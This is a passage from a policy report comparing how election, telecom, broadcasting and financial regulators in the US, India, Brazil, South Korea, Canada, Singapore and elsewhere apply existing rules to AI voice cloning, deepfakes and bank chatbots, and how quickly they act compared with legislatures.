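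Kramer also had the calls falsely display the phone number of a former state Democratic Party chair's household. The former chair was helping to run a campaign urging people to write in Biden's name on the ballot. A calling company placed 9,581 calls on the evening of 21 January, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024). The former chair learned of them from confused strangers who called back, and spent the next day trying to correct the message.

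Investigators could follow the calls back through the telephone network. An industry tracing group identified Lingo Telecom as the company that had put many of them onto the network. Lingo named the company that had sent it the calls, and that company named the calling firm, whose client was Kramer. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told other phone companies they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it didn't deal with the problem within 48 hours. A video that someone posts anonymously has no equivalent chain of companies behind it.

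### How the FCC reached its ruling

The commissioners unanimously adopted the ruling on 2 February, twelve days after the calls, and it took effect when the agency published it on 8 February. The calls probably added urgency, but the inquiry was already under way, and 26 state attorneys general had written in support before Kramer's message went out.

In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial "because a person is not speaking" the words, even if it sounds exactly like a real person. A federal appeals court had described artificial voices in similar terms in 2023. If an AI system plays recorded speech instead, the call uses a "prerecorded voice", which the law also covers. The FCC noted that no one who commented on the inquiry opposed these conclusions.

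The FCC rejected the argument that a chatbot able to hold a conversation is more like a human agent than a recording. It drew on its 2020 ruling on "soundboard" calls, in which a worker listens to the recipient and picks recorded clips to play in reply. The FCC had held that a live worker's involvement didn't exempt such calls, and it applied the same logic to AI that talks with people.

Under the ruling, callers can still use an AI voice if they have consent, although news reports often said it made all AI calls illegal. Every such message must say at the start who is responsible for it. Telemarketers need written consent and must offer a way to opt out of further calls. The consent rule applies even if the message isn't deceptive, so a candidate who clones her own voice to read an accurate list of polling places still needs permission to call people's mobile phones.

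This makes the rule much simpler to apply than a ban on deepfakes. A judge doesn't have to decide whether a voice was realistic or a joke was obvious. Those questions divided Brazil's electoral court. But the rule protects people only from unwanted calls. If Kramer had posted the same recording on social media, the 1991 law wouldn't have applied.

The FCC's ruling also gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for suing over AI calls. Recipients can sue too, for up to $1,500 per call, according to Fortune (2024). The FCC was interpreting an existing statute, so it created no new offence. Later court decisions have reduced the weight that judges must give to its interpretations.

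### What happened to the people behind the calls

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans showing a false caller ID number in order to defraud or cause harm. The agency charged $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because of the gravity of the case. At the same rate, a fine for all 9,581 calls would have exceeded $19 million.

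The best-known penalty for an AI voice call therefore didn't come from the AI ruling. The FCC penalized Kramer for using a false number and cited the cloned voice as evidence that he meant to deceive people. Even without the ruling, the 1991 law would probably have covered his calls, because they played a recording. The FCC had already used that law to fine two activists $5.1 million over calls in 2020 that tried to scare Black voters away from postal voting. The 2024 ruling matters more for AI systems that talk with people live, because those calls don't play a recording.

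In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed. It also promised to check more carefully who its customers were and whether the numbers on their calls were genuine. These checks may do more than Kramer's fine to prevent similar cases, because a phone company handles calls for many clients. The FCC penalized the person who ordered the calls and a company that carried them, but not ElevenLabs, whose software made the voice, or the magician who used it.

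New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He testified that he wanted to warn people about AI, and argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved its date. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. In November 2025, in a civil case that he ignored, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and barred him from repeating the conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

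The FCC can't collect the $6 million fine by itself. The Supreme Court confirmed in June 2026 that the agency has to rely on the Justice Department to sue for the money in federal court, where the case starts afresh (Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions*, 2026). Of those involved, only Lingo is known to have agreed to pay anything.

### The proposal on political advertising

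The FCC's attempt to regulate AI in broadcasting went less well. In May 2024 its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed requiring radio and television stations to ask anyone buying time for a political advertisement whether it contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have to say so on air and in its political file, a public record of such purchases. In July the commissioners voted three to two along party lines to seek comments on the plan, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

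The plan asked only for disclosure, which was probably as far as it could sensibly go because federal law forbids stations to censor a candidate's own advertisements. A spokesman told the Associated Press (2024) that the plan contained the strongest transparency standards the agency could enforce within its jurisdiction. That jurisdiction excluded streaming services and social media, so the same advertisement could have carried a notice on a local television station but not on a phone. Some viewers might have taken the missing notice as a sign that the phone version was authentic.

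Carr, then a commissioner in the minority, objected to the timing as well as the substance. In the *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he accused the Democratic National Committee of trying to change the rules shortly before an election and said the FCC's plan echoed that effort. The free speech group FIRE argued that the FCC had no power to impose the duty and that political opponents would abuse the complaints process. This is a realistic worry because a campaign could report a rival's advertisement to make a station nervous about running it.

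In October 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election* (Neenan, 2024) reported that Carr didn't expect new rules before the vote. Trump won and made Carr chairman, and the proposal never became a binding rule. The telephone ruling had support from both parties and needed only an interpretation of two words, whereas the advertising plan needed a new duty, so opponents had time to object and the election decided the outcome.

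### The US position in 2026

The FCC's 2024 ruling is still in place, but the agency is considering an exception for political callers. On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative economic group, asked the FCC to let callers use artificial or recorded voices for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. Four days later the FCC published *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), which expressly included AI-generated voices and allowed comments until 19 October, about two weeks before the midterm elections.

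The group accepts a limit of three calls to each person in 30 days and a requirement to let people opt out. It argues that AI voices would help campaigns speak to voters in more languages and help pollsters reach more people. It also points out that unsolicited automated political calls to landlines are already legal. This is a fair point about consistency, but tightening the landline rule would be equally consistent.

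Opponents worry about the scale. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Swenson that a decision so close to the vote would invite abuse. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice was more concerned about live conversations, in which an AI system could make false promises on a candidate's behalf and a voter couldn't easily prove later what it had promised.

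Under the exception, an AI voice would still be "artificial" in law, but a political caller would no longer need the recipient's permission to use one. Kramer's use of a false number would still have been illegal, and his message might have been too, under laws against deceiving or intimidating voters. Prosecutors could no longer simply show that the recipient hadn't agreed to the call. They would have to prove intent or deception, which is harder, and a jury acquitted Kramer on charges that required such proof.

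The request was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Whatever the FCC decides, the case shows a weakness of regulating AI by interpreting old law. Congress gave the agency power both to enforce the consent rule and to make exemptions, so a new majority of commissioners can narrow the protection without a change to the statute.

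### Broadcasting regulators in other countries

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom has added no AI rules to its Broadcasting Code, which binds television and radio licence holders. In April 2023 it sent broadcasters a note explaining that the Code already covers synthetic media. Whatever technology broadcasters use, their news must be duly accurate, their factual programmes must not materially mislead viewers, and they must treat people fairly. A channel that passed off the fake resignation video as news would probably breach the Code, while a clearly introduced AI sketch might not. Ofcom can fine most commercial broadcasters up to 5% of their revenue or £250,000, whichever is greater, and revoke a licence in serious cases. It often rules against broadcasters under the Code, but it has imposed no prominent penalty over the use of AI.

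Ofcom's Broadcasting Code doesn't cover social networks, so when Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, it used the Online Safety Act 2023. Britain had no general AI statute, but Ofcom still needed this new law to regulate online services as well as broadcasting.

China's National Radio and Television Administration has much broader authority, because online video services there also need official permission. Although China had no general AI law, the administration joined the internet regulator and two ministries in issuing binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The rules cover both services that generate synthetic content and platforms that spread it.

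The administration also enforces its own content standards. In January 2026 it began a month-long campaign against AI videos that distort literary classics, revolutionary history or well-known cartoon characters, and told platforms to remove them. Labelling such a video as AI-generated doesn't exempt it, since the objection is to how it changes the original story. Licensing online video avoids the limits on reach that Ofcom and the FCC face, but it also lets officials police taste and enforce the official version of history with the same tools they use against fakes.

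India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting relies on a binding Programme Code for television channels, made under a 1995 law on cable networks. The Code forbids defamatory material and half-truths, so it can cover deepfakes without mentioning them. In March 2020 the ministry enforced the Code by ordering two news channels in Kerala off the air for 48 hours over their coverage of riots in Delhi, but it lifted the order within a day. That case did not involve AI, and the ministry doesn't seem to have made a separate binding AI rule for television. MeitY, the information technology ministry, sets the labelling duties for social media, so the same deepfake can fall under one ministry on television and another online.

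In February 2025 the Korea Communications Commission, which then regulated both broadcasting and telecoms in South Korea, published guidelines on protecting people who use generative AI services. They apply to the companies that develop and offer those services, which broadcasting rules usually don't cover. Companies should protect people's dignity and reputation, tell users how their input data is used and give them a choice about it, and take responsibility for problems. But the guidelines aren't binding and carry no penalty for companies that ignore them. A new media commission replaced the Korea Communications Commission in October 2025, and the AI Basic Act's binding duty to label AI output took effect in January 2026.

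No broadcasting regulator in Brazil or the Philippines seems to have issued a comparable AI rule. Brazilian stations must follow the electoral court's AI rules when they carry campaign advertising. Outside campaigns, a viewer in either country who objects to a synthetic news report has to rely on general broadcasting, defamation or consumer law.

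## How do financial supervisors apply existing rules to generative AI?

Banks and stockbrokers need licences, as television stations do, but their supervisors see much more of how they work. A broadcasting authority mostly judges what a station has already aired, while a banking supervisor sends examiners to read internal files, question managers and test controls before anything has gone wrong. If the examiners find a weakness, the supervisor can order the bank to fix it, limit its business or, in serious cases, revoke its licence.

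Financial supervisors' powers apply to the firm, whatever technology it uses. India's Banking Regulation Act of 1949 lets the Reserve Bank of India inspect banks and give them binding directions. A 1992 act lets the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which supervises the stock market, make regulations for brokers, fund managers and others it registers. These acts cover banks and brokers that use AI, though Parliament did not write either act with AI in mind.

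Financial supervisors find it harder to regulate the companies that supply the AI, because these companies usually hold no financial licence. In May 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the supervisor of credit unions had no authority to examine the credit unions' technology suppliers. Britain needed an act of parliament in 2023 to give its financial regulators direct powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

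### What model risk management involves

Banks have long used mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and some of those models are wrong or are used for the wrong purpose. In 2011, US banking regulators set out a method for controlling this risk, called model risk management, and supervisors have since built on it.

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), gives a typical definition of a model as something that takes in data, finds relationships in them and presents results that the business can use. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft for public comment, proposes a similar definition. It gives the example of a spreadsheet for pricing loans, which counts as a model once the bank uses it to set the rates customers pay.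 The test depends on what a tool is used for, so a simple spreadsheet may need more checks than an advanced language model that only tidies up meeting notes.

Under the draft, an Indian bank that wants a model to score loan applicants would first write down why it needs the model, then enter it in an inventory with the names of its owner, developer, validator and approver. The bank would give the model a risk tier based on how much depends on it and how hard it is to understand. A model that decides most of the bank's lending couldn't get a low tier just because it is simple.

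Someone independent of the model's developers and users then validates it. For a scoring model, that might mean comparing its predictions for past applicants with whether they repaid. A committee of the board must approve any high-risk model. After launch, the bank monitors the results, logs every change and revalidates the model if a change is material. Retired models stay in the inventory for at least ten years so that examiners can look into old decisions.

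### Where generative AI strains the method

Unlike a conventional scoring model, which gives the same applicant the same score every time, a language model can answer the same question in different ways, and one answer in a thousand may be false. Banks therefore have to validate it by testing a sample of its answers. If a bank runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a chatbot could still give up to about 100 wrong answers in a month of 100,000 conversations. Even that estimate assumes that customers ask the same sorts of questions as the testers.

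In its draft, the Reserve Bank asks banks to control excessive variation with measures such as confidence scores. These may help with a model that classifies documents, but they probably help less with a chatbot, because a language model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

Banks also seldom have full access to the model, because most rent one from a technology company that may keep its training data and design secret. Under the draft, a bank must validate an outside model itself, even if the supplier provides a certificate. Its contract must give it enough documentation to do so, and must give audit rights to the bank and its supervisor. But another paragraph says that if a supplier doesn't disclose enough about an AI model, the bank may respond by limiting how it uses the model. The draft doesn't explain how a bank can properly validate a model it knows too little about. A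 large bank may be able to negotiate better access, while a small rural cooperative bank will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

Suppliers can also change a model after a bank has tested it. The draft lists this among the risks of depending on a few providers, along with supply chain problems. Each bank can assess its own dependence and plan a fallback, such as sending customers to human staff. A supervisor could compare banks' inventories to find out how many rely on the same model, which no bank can see for itself.

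Generative AI's answers are also hard to explain. A bank can usually trace a conventional credit score back to factors such as income and missed payments. A language model asked why it gave an answer will produce a fluent reason, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer. Specialists can estimate which inputs mattered most, but a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors, warned that such methods can be inaccurate and unstable. The paper suggested that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance if banks manage the added risk.

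The Reserve Bank's draft takes a similar approach. A bank that can't fully explain a model should test it more, restrict its use and have ways to verify its output before anyone relies on it. This works for a model that drafts a credit memo for an employee to check. A chatbot's answers reach customers before an employee can check them, so the practical solution is usually to let it quote loan terms only from an approved source, such as the bank's own rate table.

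### The main instruments

India has produced the most material of the four main countries. In August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India published the report of a committee on the "Responsible and Ethical Enablement" of AI, known as FREE-AI. The committee made 26 recommendations, including that boards approve AI policies and that firms report AI incidents. It also suggested leniency for a firm's first mistake, unless the firm had been grossly negligent. MeitY, the information technology ministry, later adapted the committee's seven principles for its national AI guidelines, which cover every sector.

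The committee's report was not binding, and the Reserve Bank followed it in June 2026 with the draft guidance on model risk. The draft covers banks, other lenders and credit bureaus, and was open for comment until 24 July. It uses the word "should" for almost every duty, and the Reserve Bank's binding directions prevail wherever the two conflict. Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) makes the draft sound stricter than it is by describing the proposals as rules "mandating" board-approved policies and model inventories. The Reserve Bank also left room for further AI requirements.

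India's securities regulator, SEBI, has a binding rule on AI. Regulation 16C, added in February 2025 by the *Securities And Exchange Board Of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025), makes a regulated firm that uses AI "solely responsible" for the privacy and security of investors' data, the output of the tools it relies on, and compliance with the law. This applies whether the firm built the tool or bought it, and however little the firm uses it. SEBI extended the same responsibility to stock exchanges and clearing corporations (AZB & Partners, 2025).

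The definition of AI tools in SEBI's rule may include "any application or software program", which is broad enough that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. This breadth probably matters little in practice, since firms were already largely responsible for their spreadsheets. The rule mainly stops a broker from telling an investor that the software company is to blame. It doesn't specify how to test a tool or what records to keep. SEBI consulted on more detailed guidelines in June 2025.

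South Korea's Financial Services Commission published AI guidelines in July 2021, before generative AI was in wide use. It asked financial firms to adopt ethical principles, make someone responsible for AI and apply stricter controls where a system could seriously affect customers' rights. An older security rule had a greater effect on generative AI, because it required firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. This made it very difficult to use models running on outside companies' servers. In August 2024 the commission announced that it would relax the rule in stages, and it began to allow generative AI services through a sandbox that gives approved firms conditional exemptions. Korean banks therefore needed the supervisor's permission to use these models when no statute restricted them. The AI Basic Act has since added to the banks' duties by classifying loan screening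 as high-impact AI.

In the Philippines and Brazil, the clearest duties on a bank's chatbot come from older rules. A 2022 Philippine law on financial consumer protection lets the central bank, the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, decide customers' claims of up to 10 million pesos. In Brazil, a 2021 resolution of the National Monetary Council governs banks' contracts for important cloud services. The contracts must give the Central Bank of Brazil access to the relevant data and documents, and banks must tell it about each contract within ten days of signing. This rule would often cover a language model supplied by another company. Under Brazil's consumer code, which the courts apply to banks, a business is also bound by sufficiently precise information it gives about an offer. A bank whose chatbot quotes a specific interest rate may therefore have to honour it.

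Canada's general AI bill died in January 2025, so the country had no AI statute when OSFI completed Guideline E-23 that September. OSFI had published the draft in November 2023, while the bill was still before Parliament, to update a 2017 guideline for banks and other deposit-takers rather than to replace the bill. From 1 May 2027, the new version also applies to insurers and every other federally regulated institution. It covers all types of models, and OSFI notes in its *Backgrounder* that it doesn't prohibit any modelling approach.

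Singapore has no general AI statute either, and its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has gone further than most in planning how firms should comply. It consulted on AI risk guidelines between November 2025 and January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, it published a handbook with case studies in March 2026, written with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. The final guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own.

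*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should follow the sections on oversight and risk management systems from October 2027. They have until October 2028 to follow those on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on staff and technical capability. MAS will consult again in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on agents. The last sections will apply almost three years after the first draft, and by then banks may be using agents very different from those MAS had in mind.

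| Country | Instrument | Stage | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | FREE-AI report, Reserve Bank committee | Published August 2025 | No |
| India | Reserve Bank guidance on model risk | Draft; comments closed July 2026 | Not in itself |
| India | SEBI regulation 16C | In force since February 2025 | Yes |
| South Korea | Financial Services Commission AI guidelines | Published July 2021 | No |
| Canada | OSFI Guideline E-23 | Takes effect May 2027 | Not in itself |
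| Singapore | MAS AI risk guidelines | Take effect in stages, October 2027 and October 2028 | Not in itself |

Guidance that is not in itself binding can still matter when a supervisor examines a firm. In Singapore, for example, ignoring a guideline from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is not an offence, but it can affect how risky MAS considers the firm, and a riskier rating can bring closer inspection and extra demands.

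### A chatbot that misstates a loan

Suppose a bank launches a chatbot built on a technology company's language model. A customer in India asks about borrowing 500,000 rupees for five years, and the chatbot offers 9% interest. The bank's real rate is 12%, which would cost the customer about 45,000 rupees more over the life of the loan. Assume too that the Reserve Bank's draft has been made final in its present form.

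Before the launch, the bank should have entered the chatbot in its inventory and assigned it a risk tier. It should have a file on the supplier's credibility and the model's limitations, a contract with the required access and audit rights, and its own validation report. The board's risk committee should be overseeing the chatbot even if its tier is low, because an outside company supplied the model. Since the chatbot generates text for customers, the bank should also have records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the chatbot fail. The chatbot must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, describe its limits, and transfer customers to a human on request. Staff need a way to shut it off.

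The draft makes the bank accountable for the error, whoever built the model. The customer complains to the bank first and can then go to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman, who can award compensation. She may have spotted the mistake before signing, because Indian lenders must first give retail borrowers a short statement of key facts, including the annual cost. If the statement showed 12%, she could refuse the loan, but she may already have turned down a better offer elsewhere. The bank can try to recover its losses from the technology company if their contract allows it.

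The Reserve Bank can inspect the file, ask why the tests missed the error, and direct the bank to take the chatbot offline. It would struggle to fine the bank just for departing from guidance, because it can impose fines only for a breach of the law or of a binding direction. If a stockbroker's chatbot had misstated a fee, SEBI would be in a stronger position, since regulation 16C already makes the broker responsible for the answer. SEBI can suspend or cancel a firm's registration for a breach.

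In Canada, once E-23 is in force, the bank should have written down the chatbot's purpose and scope and how its answers would be used. The bank should also have considered how much explanation the chatbot needs, whether it needs other controls, and whether it could treat customers unfairly. OSFI expects the bank to rate an outside model separately, and the rating determines how thorough the review must be.

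But the bank might try to exempt the chatbot from E-23's full controls, which are required only for models whose risk is not negligible. E-23 defines model risk as harm to the institution, such as financial loss, legal trouble or damage to its reputation, and a few wrong quotes would cost a large bank almost nothing. To exempt the chatbot, managers would have to overlook its effect on customers, which E-23 lists as a factor in risk ratings, and get the exemption approved and keep track of it. The Indian draft defines model risk more broadly, as the risk of adverse outcomes from a model, not only harm to the bank. It also bars banks from using any model that harms consumers.

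The Canadian bank is also responsible for its use of the model, but the customer wouldn't turn to OSFI, whose job is to keep institutions sound. A separate body, the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada, enforces a ban on giving customers false or misleading information and can fine a bank up to C$10 million. OSFI could still demand better controls and, if necessary, issue a formal direction to comply. It is unlikely to do either over one bad answer, but it might if there were a pattern of them.

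A customer misinformed by a bank's chatbot could also sue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation and didn't need any rule about AI. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the same argument from a bank would probably fail too.

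### How many firms use AI, and how well supervisors understand it

The FREE-AI committee drew on a Reserve Bank survey of 612 regulated firms, of which 127 (20.8%) were using or developing AI. Of those 127, only about 15% used tools to interpret their models' output and about 18% kept audit logs, so most of them probably could not reconstruct an AI decision for an examiner.

A survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024 found much wider use, with 75% of 118 firms already using AI. The two figures are hard to compare because the Indian sample included many small cooperative banks and lenders, while the British one was small and probably contained more large firms and more firms interested in the subject. Both surveys also used a broad definition of AI, so they are weak evidence of how many firms had a generative chatbot. In the British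 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The firms blamed their partial understanding mainly on models from outside suppliers.

There is less evidence about supervisors' own skills, and more of it comes from recommendations than from measurements. The FREE-AI committee urged regulators and supervisors to invest in training, which suggests that its members thought existing skills were insufficient. The US auditors who described the credit union supervisor's lack of power over suppliers also found that its guidance on model risk was too limited in scope and detail to help its staff and credit unions much. An examiner who knows little about language models can check that a validation report exists, but will find it much harder to judge whether the bank ran the right tests. A bank whose paperwork is better than its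 testing could therefore pass such an examiner's inspection.

### Is guidance enough?

Supervisors who favour guidance argue that a bank with a thousand models and a credit union with three need different controls, and that a detailed rule may be out of date soon after it takes effect. MAS reported "strong support" in its consultation for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, although many respondents were presumably firms that will have to follow the guidelines.

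The better argument for guidance is that binding law already covers the worst outcomes. Lending, consumer and data protection laws apply to a bank whether or not it uses AI. Guidance only has to explain how the bank can comply with them, and a supervisor who visits regularly can check whether it has followed the guidance.

This argument depends on examiners' visits. A large bank may deal with its examiners every week, but India has more than 9,000 non-bank lenders, and the Reserve Bank can't examine most of them closely. A small lender that expects no inspection has little reason to follow a document that carries no penalties, and judging by the survey's figure for audit logs, firms don't always take even basic steps unprompted. A binding rule would let the Reserve Bank fine a lender for missing records without first proving that a customer was harmed, though it wouldn't add inspectors.

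Customers have their own reason to prefer binding rules. Guidance is written for supervisors and firms, and a borrower usually can't sue a bank for skipping a validation step that a guideline recommended. She has to show that the bank broke a law, and the bank holds most of the evidence.

Binding rules could also help small banks negotiate with technology companies. A small bank now has to ask for audit rights as a favour. If the law required these rights in every bank contract for an AI model, any technology company that wanted banks as customers would have to offer them. Supervisors could also solve this problem by dealing with the largest suppliers directly, but many lack the powers to do so.

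Britain has relied on existing rules, and the Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan to write new ones for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach as a risk to consumers, but it still asked mostly for guidance. It wanted the authority to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to avoid liability for harm that AI causes.

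SEBI's rule is a possible compromise. A single binding sentence makes the firm responsible for what its AI produces, and the supervisor can describe the testing in guidance that it updates as models change. The sentence is unlikely to become outdated because it doesn't describe how the technology works. Such a rule would also give the Reserve Bank a basis for enforcement against the bank whose chatbot offered a loan at 9%.

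## Are sector regulators faster than legislatures?

Sector regulators usually adopt rules much faster than legislatures pass general AI laws, but penalties haven't come any faster. Brazil's electoral court took 54 days to turn its 2024 draft into a resolution, while the EU took 1,126 days to turn the proposed AI Act into law.

The table splits the time into three intervals: from the first public proposal to adoption, from adoption to the first day a duty binds anyone, and from that day to the first penalty or compulsory removal. For Brazil's 2024 resolution, TSE's *Audiência Pública* (2023) set 4 January 2024 as the day for publishing the drafts, and the ministers voted 54 days later, on 27 February. The resolution appeared in the court's official journal six days after the vote, on 4 March. The rule was binding 60 days after the public first saw a draft.

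| Rule | First public proposal | Adopted | First duty binds | Days to adoption | Days to effect | Days to first sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, TSE resolution 2024 | 4 Jan 2024 | 27 Feb 2024 | 4 Mar 2024 | 54 | 6 | Under a year |
| Brazil, TSE resolution 2026 | 19 Jan 2026 | 2 Mar 2026 | By 5 Mar 2026 | 42 | 3 at most | Unclear |
| India, Election Commission advisories | No public draft | 6 May 2024; 16 Jan 2025; 24 Oct 2025 | Not binding | – | – | No penalty of their own |
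| India, MeitY amendment rules | 22 Oct 2025 | 10 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 111 | 10 | None known |
| Philippines, Resolution 11064 | 28 May 2024 | 17 Sept 2024 | 26 Sept 2024 | 112 | 9 | None known |
| South Korea, article 82-8 | Nov 2023 | 20 Dec 2023 | 29 Jan 2024 | 20–49 | 40 | 672–702 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 31 May 2024 | 26 Dec 2024 | 22 Jan 2026 | 209 | 392 | None known; fines on hold |
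| EU AI Act | 21 Apr 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | 1,126 | 257 | None known |
| Brazil, PL 2338/2023 | 3 May 2023 | Not adopted | – | 1,247 by 1 Oct 2026 | – | – |
| Canada, Bill C-27 | 16 June 2022 | Died 6 Jan 2025 | – | Never; died after 935 | – | – |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. The Philippine count begins with the election chairman's memorandum on deepfakes, because no draft had been published by then. The count for article 82-8 begins when a National Assembly committee took up the problem, and would be longer if it began with an individual member's bill. The count for the AI Basic Act begins with the first bill introduced in the Assembly that eventually passed the act. Earlier bills, going back to July 2020, lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended.

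The method also makes regulators look slightly faster than they are, because they can work on a draft in private for months before the measured period begins, whereas most of a bill's development usually happens in public.

The last column looks much less favourable to regulators. In Brazil, a local judge fined Evandro Leitão over a video from the 2024 campaign, but the full electoral court didn't settle the case until 795 days after the rule took effect. South Korea's first known fines under article 82-8 came in December 2025, about 22 months after the article took effect. Entries marked "none known" may miss small fines that the press never reported.

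A rule can change behaviour before anyone is punished. Itabira Online (2024) reported that Google would stop accepting political advertisements in Brazil from May 2024 because of the court's resolution. The court presumably did not intend this. Google was probably responding to the resolution's advertising rules rather than its AI rules. Companies that sell political advertising had 60 days, ending in early May, to build a public, searchable database of those advertisements, updated in real time.

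### Where the general laws stand

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, filed Bill 2338 in May 2023. A Senate committee postponed its vote in July 2024, and by the time the bill reached the floor, senators had proposed more than 200 amendments. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) records four senators against, though accounts often call the approval unanimous. The Senate then took 97 days to send the text to the Chamber of Deputies.

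The Chamber's special committee planned to report by 25 November 2025 and vote by December (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025, *Plano de Trabalho*). The report was still unfinished on 9 June 2026, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. He also mentioned a blocked voting agenda and the need to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate. The bill was still before the Chamber on 1 October, three days before the election.

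The EU passed its AI Act but has postponed much of it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A company selling hiring software will therefore not have to meet them until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

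Canada's government put its proposed AI act into Bill C-27, together with a reform of privacy law. The bill was still in a House of Commons committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and it died along with all other unfinished government bills.

### What makes a rule quick

The Brazilian court has the clearest reason to hurry. Under article 105 of the elections law, as quoted in TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), only resolutions published by 5 March of an election year apply to that year's vote. If the court had published its 2026 amendments on 6 March, they would have missed the October election, and the next regular one is in 2028. If deputies miss a planned vote on Bill 2338, they can try again the next month.

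Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) also doesn't need a second chamber's approval. In February 2024, its seven ministers considered 12 draft resolutions in a single session (TSE's *Principais pontos das resoluções das Eleições 2024* (2024)).

Scope also affects speed. The court had to settle what campaigns and platforms may do with synthetic content, while Bill 2338 covers AI across the whole economy, which gives far more people a reason to object. While the general bill waited, a narrower bill on the rights of AI consumers cleared the Chamber's science and technology committee in June 2026 (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026), though it is still far from becoming law.

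Article 82-8 is strong evidence that legislatures aren't inherently slow. South Korea's National Assembly went from committee discussion to a final vote in seven weeks at most, and the ban took effect 40 days later. That was faster than the Philippine commission and about as fast as Brazil's court in 2024. The same Assembly took 209 days to pass the AI Basic Act and gave companies another year to prepare. It has only one chamber, so a second chamber can't explain the difference. The AI Basic Act was broader than the ban and had no approaching election as a deadline.

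A legislature with two chambers can also move quickly when it wants to. Brazil's Congress had been considering a bill to protect children online since 2022. After a YouTuber's video about the sexualisation of children caused an outcry in August 2025, both houses passed the bill before the end of the month.

Regulators without a deadline can be about as slow as legislatures. Canada's banking supervisor will have taken about 41 months to bring its model risk guideline from draft to effect, and the EU AI Act took about 45 months from proposal to its first binding duties. India's information technology ministry is a partial exception. It finished its labelling rules in under four months without an election as a deadline, though it was amending existing rules.

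Deadlines seem to affect speed more than the type of institution does. Even the EU hurried to change its own AI Act. In May 2026, less than three months before the high-risk duties were due to start, Parliament and the Council agreed to delay them.

### What speed costs

The public had little time to comment on the Brazilian rules. In 2024 the court accepted suggestions for 15 days and allowed each speaker at its hearings five minutes. The next consultation ran from 19 to 30 January 2026, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2026), a digital rights organisation that took part. To allow a deeper debate, the court extended the deadline for registering to speak (TSE's *Edital Retificado* (2026)). By contrast, the Chamber's committee held 12 public hearings on Bill 2338 between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

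The online form made things worse, because it didn't have a field for every article of the advertising code. One participant wanted services that generate banned deepfakes to share liability unless they had acted diligently, and had to submit this under an unrelated provision on campaigning inside parties. At least two others had the same problem. The deepfake proposal was serious and deserved a better hearing, but the TSE's published table of suggestions marks it as rejected without giving a reason beside it.

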